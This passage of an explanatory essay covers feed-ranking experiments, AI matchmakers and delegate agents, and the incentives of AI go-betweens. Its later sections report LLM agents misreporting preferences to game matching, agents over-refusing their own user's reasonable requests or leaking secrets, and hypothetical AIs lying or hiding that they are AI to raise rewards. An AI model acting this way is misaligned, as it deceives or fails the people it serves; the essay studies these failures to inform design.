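Switching the algorithm off had no effect, even though that comparison included 3,759 people and the one for switching it on included only 1,206. Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. X's algorithm showed posts by political activists 27% more often than the chronological feed did, and posts by news organisations 58% less often. People who switched to the algorithm began following conservative activists. Even in a chronological feed, they would then have seen 60% more posts from conservative accounts than people who had never switched. Someone who turns the algorithm off after years of using it still follows the accounts it led them to.

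This explanation may be incomplete. People who choose a chronological feed are older and better educated than other users and may differ in ways the survey didn't cover, such as wanting control. But the explanation fits the results of a 2018 experiment, in which people who were paid to leave Facebook, and so stopped seeing the accounts they followed, became less polarized. A platform could test the explanation by giving a random group of new members a chronological feed from the day they join, before the algorithm has influenced whom they follow.

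### Feeds built by researchers

On Bluesky, researchers can write their own ranking algorithm instead of adjusting a company's. William Brady and colleagues at Northwestern University and the University of Chicago gave each of 2,000 users one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and one, which they called "diversified extremity", reduced the influence of the most extreme users.

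Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed showed about 37% more moral outrage and political content before the election and nearly 80% more afterwards, according to Northwestern University. For political posts alone, Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) puts the increase after the election at 57%. People with the engagement feed came to believe that others in their network were more hostile to the opposing party, but they did not change how they posted, liked or shared. Asking users only about their own behaviour would therefore have missed the effect, which appeared in their answers about other people.

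Users also misjudged how others felt about toxic posts, though the two accounts disagree about the direction. Northwestern quotes Brady saying that users underestimated how inappropriate others found such posts. Kellogg Insight reports the opposite, that users thought their network was less tolerant of toxicity than it was, perhaps because they saw so many people objecting. Kellogg Insight's version fits better with Northwestern's remark that the researchers hadn't expected the result.

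After the election, people with the diversified feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did. Designers who want to copy the diversified feed will need the details of its algorithm, because descriptions of it differ on these too. Northwestern describes a feed that moved frequent posters down and made toxic posts less likely to appear, while Kellogg Insight says the feed only made the loudest accounts less prominent and did not assess content. Bluesky's users also lean left, so a feed there contains fewer cross-party arguments to begin with.

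Jason Burton and colleagues ran a more controlled but less realistic experiment, described in the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*. They had 500 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, vote on 72 short posts about six topics. They then asked 1,000 other people for their beliefs on those topics, showed them feeds of three posts, and asked again. They chose each person's three posts either at random or with one of four rankings.

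Showing people posts that their own political side had approved made their beliefs more polarized and less accurate than any other selection method did. Participants still rated those posts as more insightful, so a feed that replaced clicks with a survey about quality might favor such posts. Posts approved by both sides brought liberals and conservatives closer on some topics. Posts chosen to improve the group's collective accuracy did improve it, compared with both random and engagement-based selection. The experiment had about 200 people per ranking and measured beliefs immediately after they saw three posts, so it shows that the choice of posts can change opinions, but not that the changes would last in a real feed.

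### Why the results differ

| Experiment | People | Time with changed feed | Hostility between parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 | Three to four months before the last survey | Gap narrowed by 1.5 degrees |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 | 7 days | Other party 2.1 degrees warmer, or 2.5 colder |
| Meta studies, 2020 | Facebook and Instagram users | Up to three months | No detectable change |
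| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 | 7 weeks | No detectable change |
| Brady and colleagues | 2,000 | 8 weeks | People with the engagement feed saw others as more hostile |

Much of the difference comes from what each experiment changed. Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all the posts most likely to cause hostility and left everything else in place. A chronological feed changes almost everything at once. It drops strangers' viral posts but keeps everything from accounts the user follows, including attacks on the other side. Showing people fewer like-minded sources is also imprecise, because sources on either side can publish both fair-minded articles and insults. Stray and colleagues also cite this as the most likely reason their results differ from Meta's.

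The experiments also differ in how small an effect they could detect. Judging by the figures that Gauthier and colleagues report, their estimate of how switching the algorithm on affects partisanship and polarization has a margin of error of about 0.035 standard deviations, so they would probably have missed an effect as small as the 0.027 that the Challenge found. The two studies are compatible if ranking has a small effect on how people feel about the other party. The attitudes that changed in 2023 were opinions about current events, which are less settled than party loyalties.

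The results also depend on timing and platform. Most of these experiments took place around a presidential election, when feeds contain more politics and more hostility to remove. X is unusually political, and its owners have changed its algorithm repeatedly, so results from 2023 or 2024 may not hold for its current feed.

For a designer who wants less hostility, the evidence favours moving posts that attack people lower in the feed over adding material from the other side. Both experiments that moved such posts down reduced polarization, and neither made people's experience clearly worse. The main exception is Add News, which had the largest estimated effect in the Challenge without removing anything. Similarly, in an earlier Facebook experiment, people who subscribed to news outlets from the other side narrowed their partisan gap by about one degree.

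### What the tests leave out

All these experiments took place in the United States, and nearly all measured how people feel about political parties, opponents or public issues. None used a loneliness scale or measured whether people had made or kept a friend. The Challenge came closest, with a question about meaningful connections on each platform. The researchers registered this question as a separate outcome, but then combined it with the other Neely questions because they come from one survey. The paper reports only the combined score, so readers can't tell whether people felt more or less connected.

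Even a separate result would have revealed little about friendship, because the five rankings were designed to change what people read about politics. Nobody has published a comparable test of a feed that favours posts likely to keep friends in touch. The problem of effects between users would be at its worst in such a test, because a friendship involves two people. If a platform gives the new feed to a random half of its users, both friends will have it in only a quarter of friendships. Assigning whole schools, towns or groups of friends to the same feed would keep more pairs together, but the test would need more people to reach the same precision.

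The surveys would be easy to extend. Researchers could add the three-question loneliness scale, which takes less than a minute to answer. If the scale proved as precise as the Challenge's well-being measure, a study of the same size could usually detect a change of about 0.05 standard deviations. Researchers could also ask both members of each pair of friends whether they had spoken in the past month, which would show whether a feed that people say they like also keeps them in touch.

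## Objectives for an AI that introduces people to each other

None of the feed experiments counted new friendships, but a system that introduces people can measure its results more directly. Introducing people is also harder than recommending posts, which only have to interest the reader and can be shown to a million people. Both people must agree to an introduction, and each has time for only a few. A successful introduction can also look like a failure in the company's logs, because someone who finds a partner may delete the app.

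### Scoring a pair

Engineers call this reciprocal recommendation, because a suggestion succeeds only if both people want the match. The system estimates how likely each person is to say yes to the other, then combines the two estimates into one score. Averaging them is a poor choice, because one person's enthusiasm can hide the other's indifference. The harmonic mean avoids this:

harmonic mean = 2 × (A's interest in B) × (B's interest in A) ÷ (sum of the two interests)

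*Delegation Asymmetry in Agentic Recommender Systems* (Leshchikova, Zaytsev and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to RECON, a dating recommender from 2010. The table compares the approach with taking the average or the product of the two estimates. The product is the chance that both people say yes if the estimates are accurate and the two decisions are independent.

| Pair | A's interest in B | B's interest in A | Average | Harmonic mean | Product |
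|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Balanced | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Lukewarm | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The average is the same for the first two pairs, while the other two scores are clearly higher for the balanced one. But the harmonic mean also ranks the lukewarm pair above the one-sided pair, even though the one-sided pair is more than twice as likely to match.

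That may still be the right order. Suppose the system shows the keener person in each of 100 one-sided pairs the other's profile. The keener people send 90 requests and get 9 matches, or nine refusals for every match. A hundred lukewarm pairs produce 20 requests and 4 matches, or four refusals for every match. The product suits a designer who wants as many matches as possible, and the harmonic mean suits one who also wants to spare people unwanted requests. The system could instead show the profile to the less interested person first. The 100 one-sided pairs would then produce 10 requests and the same 9 matches, with only one refusal.

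### Matching everyone at once

An AI that scores each pair well can still send everyone to the same few people, as in the crowding example. Deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, matches everyone at once. It is designed to produce a stable matching, in which nobody would rather be alone and no two people would both prefer each other to their assigned partners.

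Suppose three newcomers to a profession and three mentors rank each other.

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (newcomer) | Xia | Yan | Zoe |
| Ben (newcomer) | Yan | Xia | Zoe |
| Cleo (newcomer) | Xia | Yan | Zoe |
| Xia (mentor) | Ben | Ana | Cleo |
| Yan (mentor) | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
| Zoe (mentor) | Ana | Ben | Cleo |

The newcomers do the asking:

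1. Ana and Cleo ask Xia, and Ben asks Yan. Xia prefers Ana, so she provisionally keeps Ana and turns Cleo down. Yan provisionally keeps Ben.
2. Cleo asks Yan, who prefers Ben and turns her down.
3. Cleo asks Zoe, who has no other request. Every newcomer now has a mentor, so the matches become final: Ana with Xia, Ben with Yan, and Cleo with Zoe.

This result is stable. Cleo would rather have Xia or Yan, but both prefer the newcomer they already have. Xia would rather have Ben, but Ben prefers Yan.

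The newcomers have no reason to lie about their preferences. Mentors accept people only provisionally, so a newcomer whose favourite mentor turns them down has the same chance with the next mentor as if they had asked that mentor first.

The mentors may have a reason to lie about their preferences. If Xia pretends to prefer Cleo to Ana, she turns Ana down in the first round. Ana then asks Yan, who prefers her to Ben and drops him. Ben asks Xia, who drops Cleo, and Cleo again ends up with Zoe. Xia now has Ben, her first choice, instead of Ana, her second, but Ana and Ben each get their second choice instead of their first.

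The honest procedure would have given Xia the same result if the mentors had done the asking. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, explain that deferred acceptance always gives the asking side its best stable matching and the other side its worst. They also cite the economist Alvin Roth's proof that no procedure can both guarantee a stable matching and make honesty the best policy for everyone. A designer therefore has to decide which side asks. On a dating app where men send most of the messages, letting women ask would give the advantage to the side that now receives most of the unwanted messages.

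The method is harder to apply to friendship, where everyone is in one pool. Suppose Ana's first choice is Ben, Ben's is Cleo and Cleo's is Ana, and all three rank Dan last. Whoever is paired with Dan is the first choice of one of the other two, and those two would both rather be together, so no pairing is stable. The method also needs each person to rank the others, which nobody can do for thousands of strangers. An AI matchmaker could produce those rankings if it knew enough about each person.

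### Matchmakers that interview people

Several companies are building matchmakers that learn about people by talking to them. In June 2025, Justin McLeod, then chief executive of Hinge, described the idea in *Hinge's CEO says dating isn't something people should leave up to AI* (Nolan, 2025). Users would tell a "personal matchmaker" about their personality, values and interests instead of searching through hundreds of profiles, and it would make fewer, more carefully chosen introductions. McLeod blamed social media's harms on its objective, which he said was "engagement and retention and not belonging and connection", and warned that AI could make those harms worse. He wanted AI to coach people and suggest matches, but not to form the relationship for them. Tinder, which has the same owner as Hinge, already had a chatbot that could write messages to potential matches.

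McLeod left Hinge at the end of that year to run Overtone, a matchmaking service that began as a project inside Hinge. Fortune (2025) reported that Match Group, which owns Hinge and Tinder, would lead Overtone's first funding round and that Match's chief executive would join Overtone's board. By August 2026 Overtone had raised $18 million, according to SEXTECHGUIDE's *Dating Appdates (Aug '26)* (2026). It planned to launch in a few places later that year. The company describes a voice-based service with "highly curated introductions" and without public profiles, swiping or several chats at once. It has released few other details.

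*AI Dating App* (Song, 2026) describes Known, another new service, which replaces swiping with a 30-minute voice interview. At one Known event, guests opened an envelope to find out whom the AI had chosen for them (*No more swiping?*, South China Morning Post, 2026). Meta took a smaller step in September 2025, when it gave Facebook Dating an assistant that users can ask for a particular kind of person and a feature that picks a surprise match for them.

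The companies have commercial reasons for this, since dating apps are losing users. Marketplace's *Dating apps are refocusing in hopes of regaining users* (2026) reported in December that Hinge and Grindr were betting on AI matchmakers, in-person events and premium subscriptions.

An interview can reveal things that a swipe can't, such as whether someone wants children or has just moved to a new city. But people may be wrong about what they want or lie about themselves. Marketplace spoke to a woman in Chicago whose Hinge match was shorter than he had claimed and had no job, although his profile said he did. He could have made the same claims to an interviewer. Hinge now lets friends and family add comments to a profile, but this is a weak check because the user chooses which ones to show.

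A company could test whether interviews improve its introductions by interviewing everyone and making two lists of possible introductions, one based on the interviews and one on past behaviour. For each introduction, it could pick a list at random, without telling either person which, and then compare how many pairs from each list wanted to meet again.

### Agents that talk first

A delegate agent does more than a matchmaker because it talks to other people, or to their agents, on a user's behalf. Hoshino and colleagues describe a research system in which two agents, each playing a real user, go on a virtual date and discuss family plans or a career conflict. Another model then scores the couple's compatibility. The system's designers reported that it predicted whether relationships would last much better than matching on hobbies, income and education did. However, each agent's accuracy is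 limited by the information it has about the person it plays.

An agent that contacts real people also needs them to be willing to talk to it. Leshchikova and colleagues surveyed 2,617 users of the dating platform Fledge.Love in November and December 2025 to find out how many would be. The users looked at mock-ups of an agent that would message their matches for them. They said how they would feel about using one while they were away and about getting a reply from someone else's agent.

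The researchers put both questions on one scale of openness to agents, measured in standard deviations. Someone slightly below average, at −0.38, had an even chance of saying that they would or might try their own agent. The even-chance point for engaging with another person's agent was +0.32, a gap of 0.71 before rounding. The gap also appears in the raw answers, where 41% of people were more positive about sending an agent than about dealing with one, and only 2% were less positive.

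Leshchikova and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the platform paired people at random. They counted each pair twice, once with each person's agent making the contact.

| | Only definite answers count | "Might" counts as half |
|---|---|---|
| Would send an agent | 38% | 50% |
| Would engage with someone else's agent | 11.6% | 25.6% |
| Both conditions hold | 4.4% | 12.8% |

The last row is the product of the first two. The result also depends on who contacts whom. Counting only definite answers, women would engage with 8.4% of men's agents, and men would engage with 13.4% of women's.

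These low rates are not unusual for dating. Women on the South Korean platform that Çeldir studied accepted about 8% to 13% of the messages people wrote to them, though these figures record behaviour and so aren't strictly comparable with what people expected to do. But the effort of writing messages limits how many a person sends, and an agent has no such limit.

About a quarter of users were what the researchers call "asymmetric delegators". Of these, 98% would or might use an agent, but only 10% would definitely engage with one that contacted them. Interest in agents was higher among people whose matches rarely led to conversations and who were upset about it. These users may benefit most from help, but a company could exploit their frustration to sell them an agent.

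The survey has several weaknesses. The respondents had not used a working agent, they came from a single platform, and 91% of them answered in Russian. The two main questions differed in wording as well as in who was using the agent, and the wording could explain some of the gap. Two of the four authors work at Fleamily, Inc., and the platform designed and ran the survey for its own product research. The finding is still discouraging for anyone hoping to sell such agents. The researchers have released the data so others can check the result.

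In a separate survey of 2,894 users of the platform, 79% of those who gave a rating were interested in an AI summary of their personality for their profile, but only 62% in AI tips for a conversation. People seem more willing to let AI describe them than to let it take part in their conversations, which favours the matchmaker over the delegate.

### Whether agents report preferences honestly

Agents that rank potential partners for their users might also try to game the matching procedure. Hoshino and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since surpassed. In each trial, five agents sought places with five others in a job, high-school or nursery-school market. Every agent knew everyone's preferences, which makes cheating easier. The agents either negotiated freely or submitted rankings to one of five matching procedures.

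Under deferred acceptance, the agents mostly submitted their true rankings. For the two sets of preferences with comparable data from an earlier experiment on people, 95% of agents did so, compared with about 55% of people. Being truthful was the best strategy for both, but many people didn't realise this or didn't trust the procedure.

The agents lied much more often under the Boston mechanism, which Boston once used to assign school places. It works like deferred acceptance except that every acceptance is final. Someone who asks for a popular first choice and fails may find their second choice already taken, so it can help to claim a safer option as a favourite. Lying often got agents a better partner than they would have had if everyone had been honest, sometimes at another agent's expense. A matchmaking app that gave each introduction to the first suitable person to request it would create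 a similar incentive to lie about preferences.

Deferred acceptance, a matching procedure, also worked better than letting agents negotiate. It produced a stable matching in at least 86% of trials in every setting. When agents negotiated with partners assigned at random in each round, they reached one in at most 60% of trials in any setting. Agents that could choose whom to approach did better, and in a few settings nearly always reached a stable matching, but most of their rates were below 70%. This counts against a service where delegate agents settle matches among themselves.

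These results may not carry over to dating. Only the asking side submitted rankings, so the experiment did not test agents in Xia's position, who can gain by lying under deferred acceptance. The researchers also gave each agent an exact list of preferences, whereas a real delegate would have to work out what its user wants. Finally, agents were less honest in the job market than in the school markets, even though the preferences were identical.

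### Consent, disclosure, caps and reports

Delegate agents need the consent of the people they contact as well as the people who use them. A platform can ask each user whether they will accept messages from agents, and treat no answer as a refusal. Leshchikova and colleagues suggest predicting who is receptive and sending agents only to them. If a platform let agents contact only the quarter of users predicted to be most receptive, the share of contacts that recipients would definitely engage with would rise from 11.6% to 39.4%. But when the researchers tested their predictions on people whose answers to the main question they had held back, nearly a fifth of those in the top quarter had rejected such contact outright. Platforms therefore still need to ask users for consent, though predictions can help them choose among those who agree.

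A stricter rule would let people use an agent only if they were willing to engage with other people's agents. The researchers estimate that this would exclude 65% of likely users and roughly halve the number of agent conversations that both sides wanted. It would also remove most of the asymmetric delegators.

Consent means little without disclosure, because people can't refuse an agent they have mistaken for a person. Leshchikova and colleagues cite interviews with people who felt betrayed when they learned that AI had written messages they received. A label identifying the agent as AI should appear before the first message, and the platform should tell both people when the human takes over from the agent. Disclosure also benefits honest users, since people trust a profile less if they merely suspect that AI wrote it.

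Caps matter more when sending a message takes no effort. Suppose 380 of a platform's 1,000 users have agents, and each agent contacts 20 people a day. The average user would receive 7.6 messages a day. At the survey's rate of 11.6%, about 880 of the 7,600 messages would be welcome and 6,700 would not. If the platform instead sent only two messages a day to each person in the most receptive quarter, about 200 would be welcome and 300 would not. People would receive far fewer welcome messages, but the number of unwelcome messages for each welcome one would fall from 7.6 to 1.5. The uncapped estimate is probably too optimistic, because people would tire of answering several agents a day.

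The cap should apply to messages received. A cap only on messages sent still lets everyone write to the same popular person, which is Couchers.org's complaint about Couchsurfing's weekly limit. Deferred acceptance can include a cap on receiving, because each person can provisionally keep as many requests as they have time for and turn down the rest.

Finally, the matchmaker needs private reports from both people, like those Hinge collects through "We Met", because a long conversation between two agents isn't a successful introduction. The company should also ask each person whether the other matched the description. It can then calculate

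success rate = introductions that both people were glad of ÷ all introductions made

Tokyo's government-run dating app has led to 285 marriages, according to SEXTECHGUIDE, but we can't judge its success rate without knowing how many people joined. Citing only the marriages has the same survivorship bias as counting only Couchsurfing's successful visits. A matchmaker could also raise its success rate by introducing only the people who are easiest to match, so the company should report both that rate and the share of members who received no introduction.

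## What would give an AI go-between a reason to be honest

An AI go-between introduces people, carries information between them or speaks for them. It can see things that the people it serves can't, just as a matchmaking company can see which good introductions it never made while its members can't. Honest brokering means not misleading any of these people or holding back good matches for the go-between's own gain. Whether a go-between brokers honestly depends partly on how its owner makes money and partly on what its developers train it to do.

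### Keeping people apart or bringing them together

The sociologist Ronald Burt described the go-between's advantage in *Structural Holes* (1992). A structural hole is a gap between people who have no direct contact. Someone who knows both sides hears of opportunities early and can bargain with each from a stronger position. Burt calls a broker who profits in this way *tertius gaudens*, Latin for "the third who benefits". Such a broker may keep the two sides apart or encourage conflict between them, according to the textbook chapter *Structural Holes and Brokerage*. But Burt thinks the broker's advantage depends more on the two sides' uncertainty, for example about what the other would accept, than on any hostility between them.

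A broker can also be a *tertius iungens*, "the third who joins", who introduces strangers or helps people who already know each other work together. David Obstfeld introduced this idea in *Social Networks, the Tertius Iungens Orientation, and Involvement in Innovation* (2005), a study of a car manufacturer's engineering division. It found that employees inclined to broker this way were more involved in innovation. But a broker who joins two people gives up control over them, so the broker's reward has to come from something else, such as a reputation for being helpful.

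Reputation can keep human brokers honest. The review *Bridges, brokers and boundary spanners in collaborative networks* points out that brokers lose their advantage if people find them untrustworthy. It cites a study of Chinese and Taiwanese technology firms in which colleagues trusted go-betweens more than they trusted other people. But colleagues can compare what a go-between told them, while two members of a dating app who were never introduced don't know there is anything to compare.

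### How intermediaries profit from detours

Shopping malls put their most popular stores far apart so that customers walk past the others. Hagiu and Jullien (2007), in *Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?*, model an intermediary that does something similar. It knows which of two stores each customer would prefer and earns money from every visit to either store.

Suppose 100 customers each value a visit to the right store at 1 and a visit to the wrong one at 0.2. Half of them value the time and effort a visit takes at 0.4, and the other half at 0.8. A customer who goes to the right store first has no reason to visit the other. One who goes to the wrong store first will continue to the right one, so the intermediary is paid twice.

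| Customers sent to the wrong store first | Customers who use the service | Visits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| One in three | 100 | 133 |
| All | 50 | 100 |

When the intermediary misdirects one customer in three, those with the higher cost just break even on average. If it misdirects more than that, they stop using the service. The intermediary therefore profits most by wasting as much of people's time as it can without driving them away, as with the "moreish" feeds that keep people scrolling.

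Charging customers for access weakens this incentive, because they will pay more for a service that wastes less of their time. Hagiu and Jullien (2013) confirm this in a later model, in *Strategic Search Diversion, Product Affiliation and Platform Competition*. But in the earlier model, diversion disappeared only when customers couldn't reach the stores without the intermediary, and the intermediary both charged for access and subsidised visits.

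Commissions can bias advice in a similar way. *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2011) studies advisers who are paid by the providers of the financial products or health services they recommend. Dating apps have an equivalent. Tinder's premium features include showing a member's likes to recipients before likes from other people, according to the US advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative. Recipients therefore see a ranking that someone else has paid to change.

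Unlike a product, a recommended partner can reject the person, which gives a matchmaker another way to prolong the search. *(Mis-)Matchmaker* (Gieselmann, 2025) models a monopoly platform whose members pay a fee or watch adverts in each period and receive one recommendation. In the model, everyone agrees on who is most desirable, and total benefit is highest when the platform pairs people of similar desirability. If the platform can't charge high enough fees, it earns more by often recommending people to partners who will reject them, and knowing more about its members makes this easier.

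The platform could instead charge each member a high price for an immediate good match. Gieselmann gives three reasons it might not: it may be unable to set high fees, members may accept adverts more readily than an upfront payment, and overconfident members may underestimate how long they will search and so how much they will pay.

*Pricing Strategies for Online Dating Platforms* (Cui and Hamilton, 2022) compares subscriptions with a single payment for the whole search. In their model, a subscription platform that can choose whom to show maximises profit by showing people their worst potential matches, while a platform that charges once shows them the best. The single payment also earns more when running costs are low. Both papers are theoretical, and neither shows that any real app withholds good matches.

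### A $20 subscription

Suppose members pay $20 at the start of each month until they find someone or give up. The average revenue from each member is

revenue = monthly fee ÷ (share matched each month + share quitting each month)

The table compares an honest service with one that withholds good matches, using invented rates.

| Service | Matched each month | Quit each month | Average months paid | Revenue per member | Matched in the end |
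|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 25% | 5% | 3.3 | $67 | 83% |
| Withholding | 10% | 10% | 5.0 | $100 | 50% |
| Withholding, and members notice | 10% | 25% | 2.9 | $57 | 29% |

Withholding raises revenue by half but leaves half of the members without a partner. It no longer raises revenue when more than 20% of members quit each month, because members then leave faster than they would leave an honest service.

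Recommendations from happy couples can also make honesty more profitable. If every three matched members bring in two new ones, who then do the same, each original member is eventually worth $150 under either policy. With more recruits than that, the honest service earns more. But this incentive fades once a platform stops growing, as in Çeldir's model.

It is less clear whether competition helps. INSEAD Knowledge describes a model in which competition between subscription matchmakers keeps profit margins low, so each loses less when a customer finds a partner and has more reason to improve its matching. But in Hagiu and Jullien's later model, competing platforms diverted people at least as much as a monopoly did, and competition for advertisers increased the diversion. The results may differ because the companies earn money in different ways. If so, competition is a better safeguard for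 subscription services than for those that depend on adverts.

### Changing the fee

A success fee, which a member pays on finding a match, can remove the gain from withholding. If the fee is F dollars on top of the subscription, the honest service earns 67 + 0.83F dollars per member and the withholding one earns 100 + 0.5F. The two earn the same when F is 100, and the honest service earns more when F is higher.

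Members can avoid the fee by hiding their matches. If 40% of matched members do so, the fee has to be $167 to have the same effect. The company can game the fee too, by counting a single polite date as a success or exaggerating each person's interest to the other. The company could prevent this by charging only if both people privately confirm three months later that they are glad they met, but by then the payment is harder to collect. A success fee gives the company another reason to neglect people who are hard to match.

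A flat fee for the whole search removes the gain from delay, but once the company has been paid, it has little reason to do the work. Suppose each member costs the company $1 a month to serve. Honest service then costs $3.33 per member and withholding costs $5, so honesty saves only $1.67. Service so poor that 25% of members quit each month costs even less, at $2.86. Cui and Hamilton give the example of Selective Search, a matchmaking firm whose contracts promise a set number of introductions over a set period. The quota prevents the firm from doing nothing, but the firm could still meet it with poor introductions.

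Groundwork Collaborative criticises Hinge for advertising itself as "designed to be deleted" while offering discounts on six-month subscriptions. When members pay in advance, Hinge gains nothing from delaying a match within the six months, except perhaps a renewal, but members who notice poor service can't withhold payment.

Easy cancellation makes withholding good matches riskier for a company, but only if members notice. They can't see the matches they didn't get, and a run of poor ones may look like bad luck. A company could also save a good match until someone tries to cancel. An auditor could check for this by comparing the quality of the matches members are offered before and after they open the cancellation page.

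### Duties, disclosure and audits

In law, someone who agrees to act for another person generally owes them loyalty. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, applies this principle to AI but warns that the usual ways of enforcing it may not be enough. Incentives, monitoring and penalties are harder to use on systems that make decisions nobody can interpret, at great speed and scale.

A go-between also has to be loyal to two people whose interests may conflict. It can't get each of them the best deal from the other, but it can promise both that it will not lie to them, take secret payments to favour anyone, use what they confide against them, or withhold a suitable match for its owner's benefit. A general duty to act in members' "best interests" would be easier to evade, because the owner could claim that every withheld match was unsuitable.

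Equal disclosure means telling both people the same facts about who pays the go-between and how it chose them. Inderst and Ottaviani warn that compulsory disclosure can have unintended effects. Kellogg Insight's *Commissions, Kickbacks, and Consumers* says disclosure is good policy when an adviser has no reputation to protect. When reputation already restrains the adviser, commissions can make advice more efficient, and disclosing them may discourage such advice. This defence of commissions is weaker for matchmaking, because paying to be seen first is little evidence that someone is a good match.

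Disclosure may also fail to change behaviour. Inderst and Ottaviani's *How (not) to Pay for Advice* quotes a warning that people may keep trusting a mortgage broker even after learning of a conflict of interest. A matchmaker's disclosure also needs to be specific. Members learn much less from "We may consider commercial factors" than from "this person paid to appear first".

An audit can directly test whether the go-between withholds good matches without a legitimate reason. The company would log the best introductions available to each member and its reason for not making them. Legitimate reasons include a safety report or a person who already has too many requests. An auditor could then give a random group of members the best available introductions, within the same limits, and compare their results with everyone else's. About 100 people per group would usually be enough to detect a rise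 in the monthly match rate from 10% to 25%. A rise from 22% to 25% would require about 3,200 per group.

A company can defeat such an audit by never learning who would suit whom. Gieselmann cites a model in which a platform has reason to invest in faster searches but not in better matches. The auditor should therefore check whether another prediction method, given the same data, finds better introductions. A published matching rule such as deferred acceptance would also leave the company less room for favouritism.

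### What the owner earns and what the AI learns

Changing how the company is paid doesn't automatically change what the AI learns to do. A company that charges success fees might still train its AI matchmaker to increase messages, because it can count those the same day. The AI would then favour popular members, as the South Korean dating platform did.

As with feeds, the way engineers choose between versions can also give an AI a long-term incentive, in this case to withhold matches. Suppose engineers test the honest and withholding services from the $20 example and keep whichever earns more per member. Both have earned $20 after one month, but after six months the honest version has earned $59 and the withholding version $74, so the engineers keep the withholding version. They may never look at its recommendations, or they may believe that members are staying because they like the service.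 A reviewer therefore needs to know what the company gains from a successful match, what reward the AI is trained on and how engineers choose between versions.

### What a reward summed over users permits

The obvious way to serve several people is to add up their benefits. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, write the objective as

total = sum over users of (weight of the user × benefit to that user)

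and let the AI choose only among permitted actions. Without limits on what is permitted, the AI can increase the total by treating someone badly. The table gives three invented cases in which everyone has a weight of 1.

| What the AI does | Effect on each person | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Introduces Dan, a patient listener, to ten lonely people whose company he won't enjoy | Dan −6, the others +1 each | +4 |
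| Tells Ana and Ben, falsely, that each is very keen on the other | +2 each when they rate the conversation | +4 |
| Tells Ana about debts that Ben mentioned in confidence | Ana +4, Ben −3 | +1 |

Dan needs a minimum guarantee that the AI will propose an introduction only if it expects both people to be better off than without one, unless someone knowingly volunteers.

Ana and Ben give their ratings before the date, which is too early. If they each then lose 3 from meeting, the total falls to −2, so asking them afterward would remove the incentive for this lie. The go-between also needs a rule against false statements, because some lies are never discovered.

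Giving Ben more weight would not reliably protect his secret. Doubling his weight makes the total for this disclosure −2, but the total would be positive again if the secret were worth 7 to Ana. A fixed rule that the AI shares private information only with people the information's owner has authorised is safer. Yang and colleagues treat access to information this way, as a limit on which actions are permitted rather than another benefit to weigh.

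It can be harder to avoid sacrificing some users for others when a system has to learn about something new. *Recommendation Systems and Self Motivated Users* (Bahar, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz, 2018) describes an innkeeper who wants to find out whether a new restaurant is better than the old one. Each guest meets the previous guest and hears how dinner went, so one bad report could put everyone off. In the paper's solution, the innkeeper reveals only some of the earlier results. A guest asked to try the new restaurant can't tell whether earlier guests liked it or the innkeeper still needs to find out. With very small payments, every guest has reason to follow the advice, and the innkeeper very probably learns which restaurant is better.

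Every guest goes willingly, but only because the innkeeper has controlled what they know. A matchmaker has a similar problem with new members, because someone has to meet them first. It can be more honest than the innkeeper by telling people it knows little about the newcomer and asking who is willing to meet them.

Even an objective that rewards kindness can encourage deception. In *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents*, Cimpeanu and Stewart (2023) simulated people who divided money with one another and with a few AI agents that encouraged fair offers. Some populations became fair, some stayed selfish, and in others people learned to be fair to the AI agents but remained selfish with one another. The agents could often get good results without hiding that they were AI, but in a second game, where helping others meant giving something up, deception made it easier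 to encourage cooperation. Real people may react more strongly than simulated ones, since Hoshino and colleagues cite an experiment in which 3,552 participants trusted and cooperated less when they knew their partner was a language model. An AI rewarded only for cooperation would therefore have a reason to hide what it is, so disclosure has to be a fixed rule too.

### Keeping two people's confidences

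Current models don't reliably keep one user's information from another. Yang and colleagues tested 26 models in simulated workplaces. In one example, the models had to guard salary records that a human resources director could see but an engineer could not. Some simulated users falsely claimed to have permission. The table gives three of the models' scores, out of 100, for protecting information and for serving people entitled to it.

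| Model | Privacy | Usefulness to authorised users |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |

GPT-5.6-Sol protected almost everything, partly by refusing requests it should have answered. Claude-Sonnet-5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth. A matchmaker may talk to the same people for months, so a single-question test would miss this decline.

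An agent that represents only one person has a different problem, which is that it may fail to serve that person. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested 13 models in conversations with someone whose interests might conflict with those of the agent's user. In one example, an agent selling a used car tells the buyer its user's secret minimum of $12,000, then accepts $11,500 under pressure and adds that the seller is "pretty motivated". Nine models failed in fewer than 20% of cases. Three failed in 54% to 75% of cases, mostly by refusing reasonable requests from their own user.

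Li and Shi improved some models with written rules, such as treating the other person as an unverified stranger and refusing without revealing what the secret is about, for example by saying "I can't discuss that" instead of "I can't share their medical history". These rules sometimes made agents refuse their own user, but labelling each message with its sender reduced such refusals from nine of 12 test cases to three.

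They argue that a trade-off between leaking secrets and refusing too much is inherent. Their evidence comes largely from attempts to improve small models. GLM-5.3 scored high on both of Yang and colleagues' measures, which suggests that better models may largely avoid the trade-off, although the tests differ. Both studies used language models to play the other people. Li works at Pine AI, which sells agents that negotiate on people's behalf.

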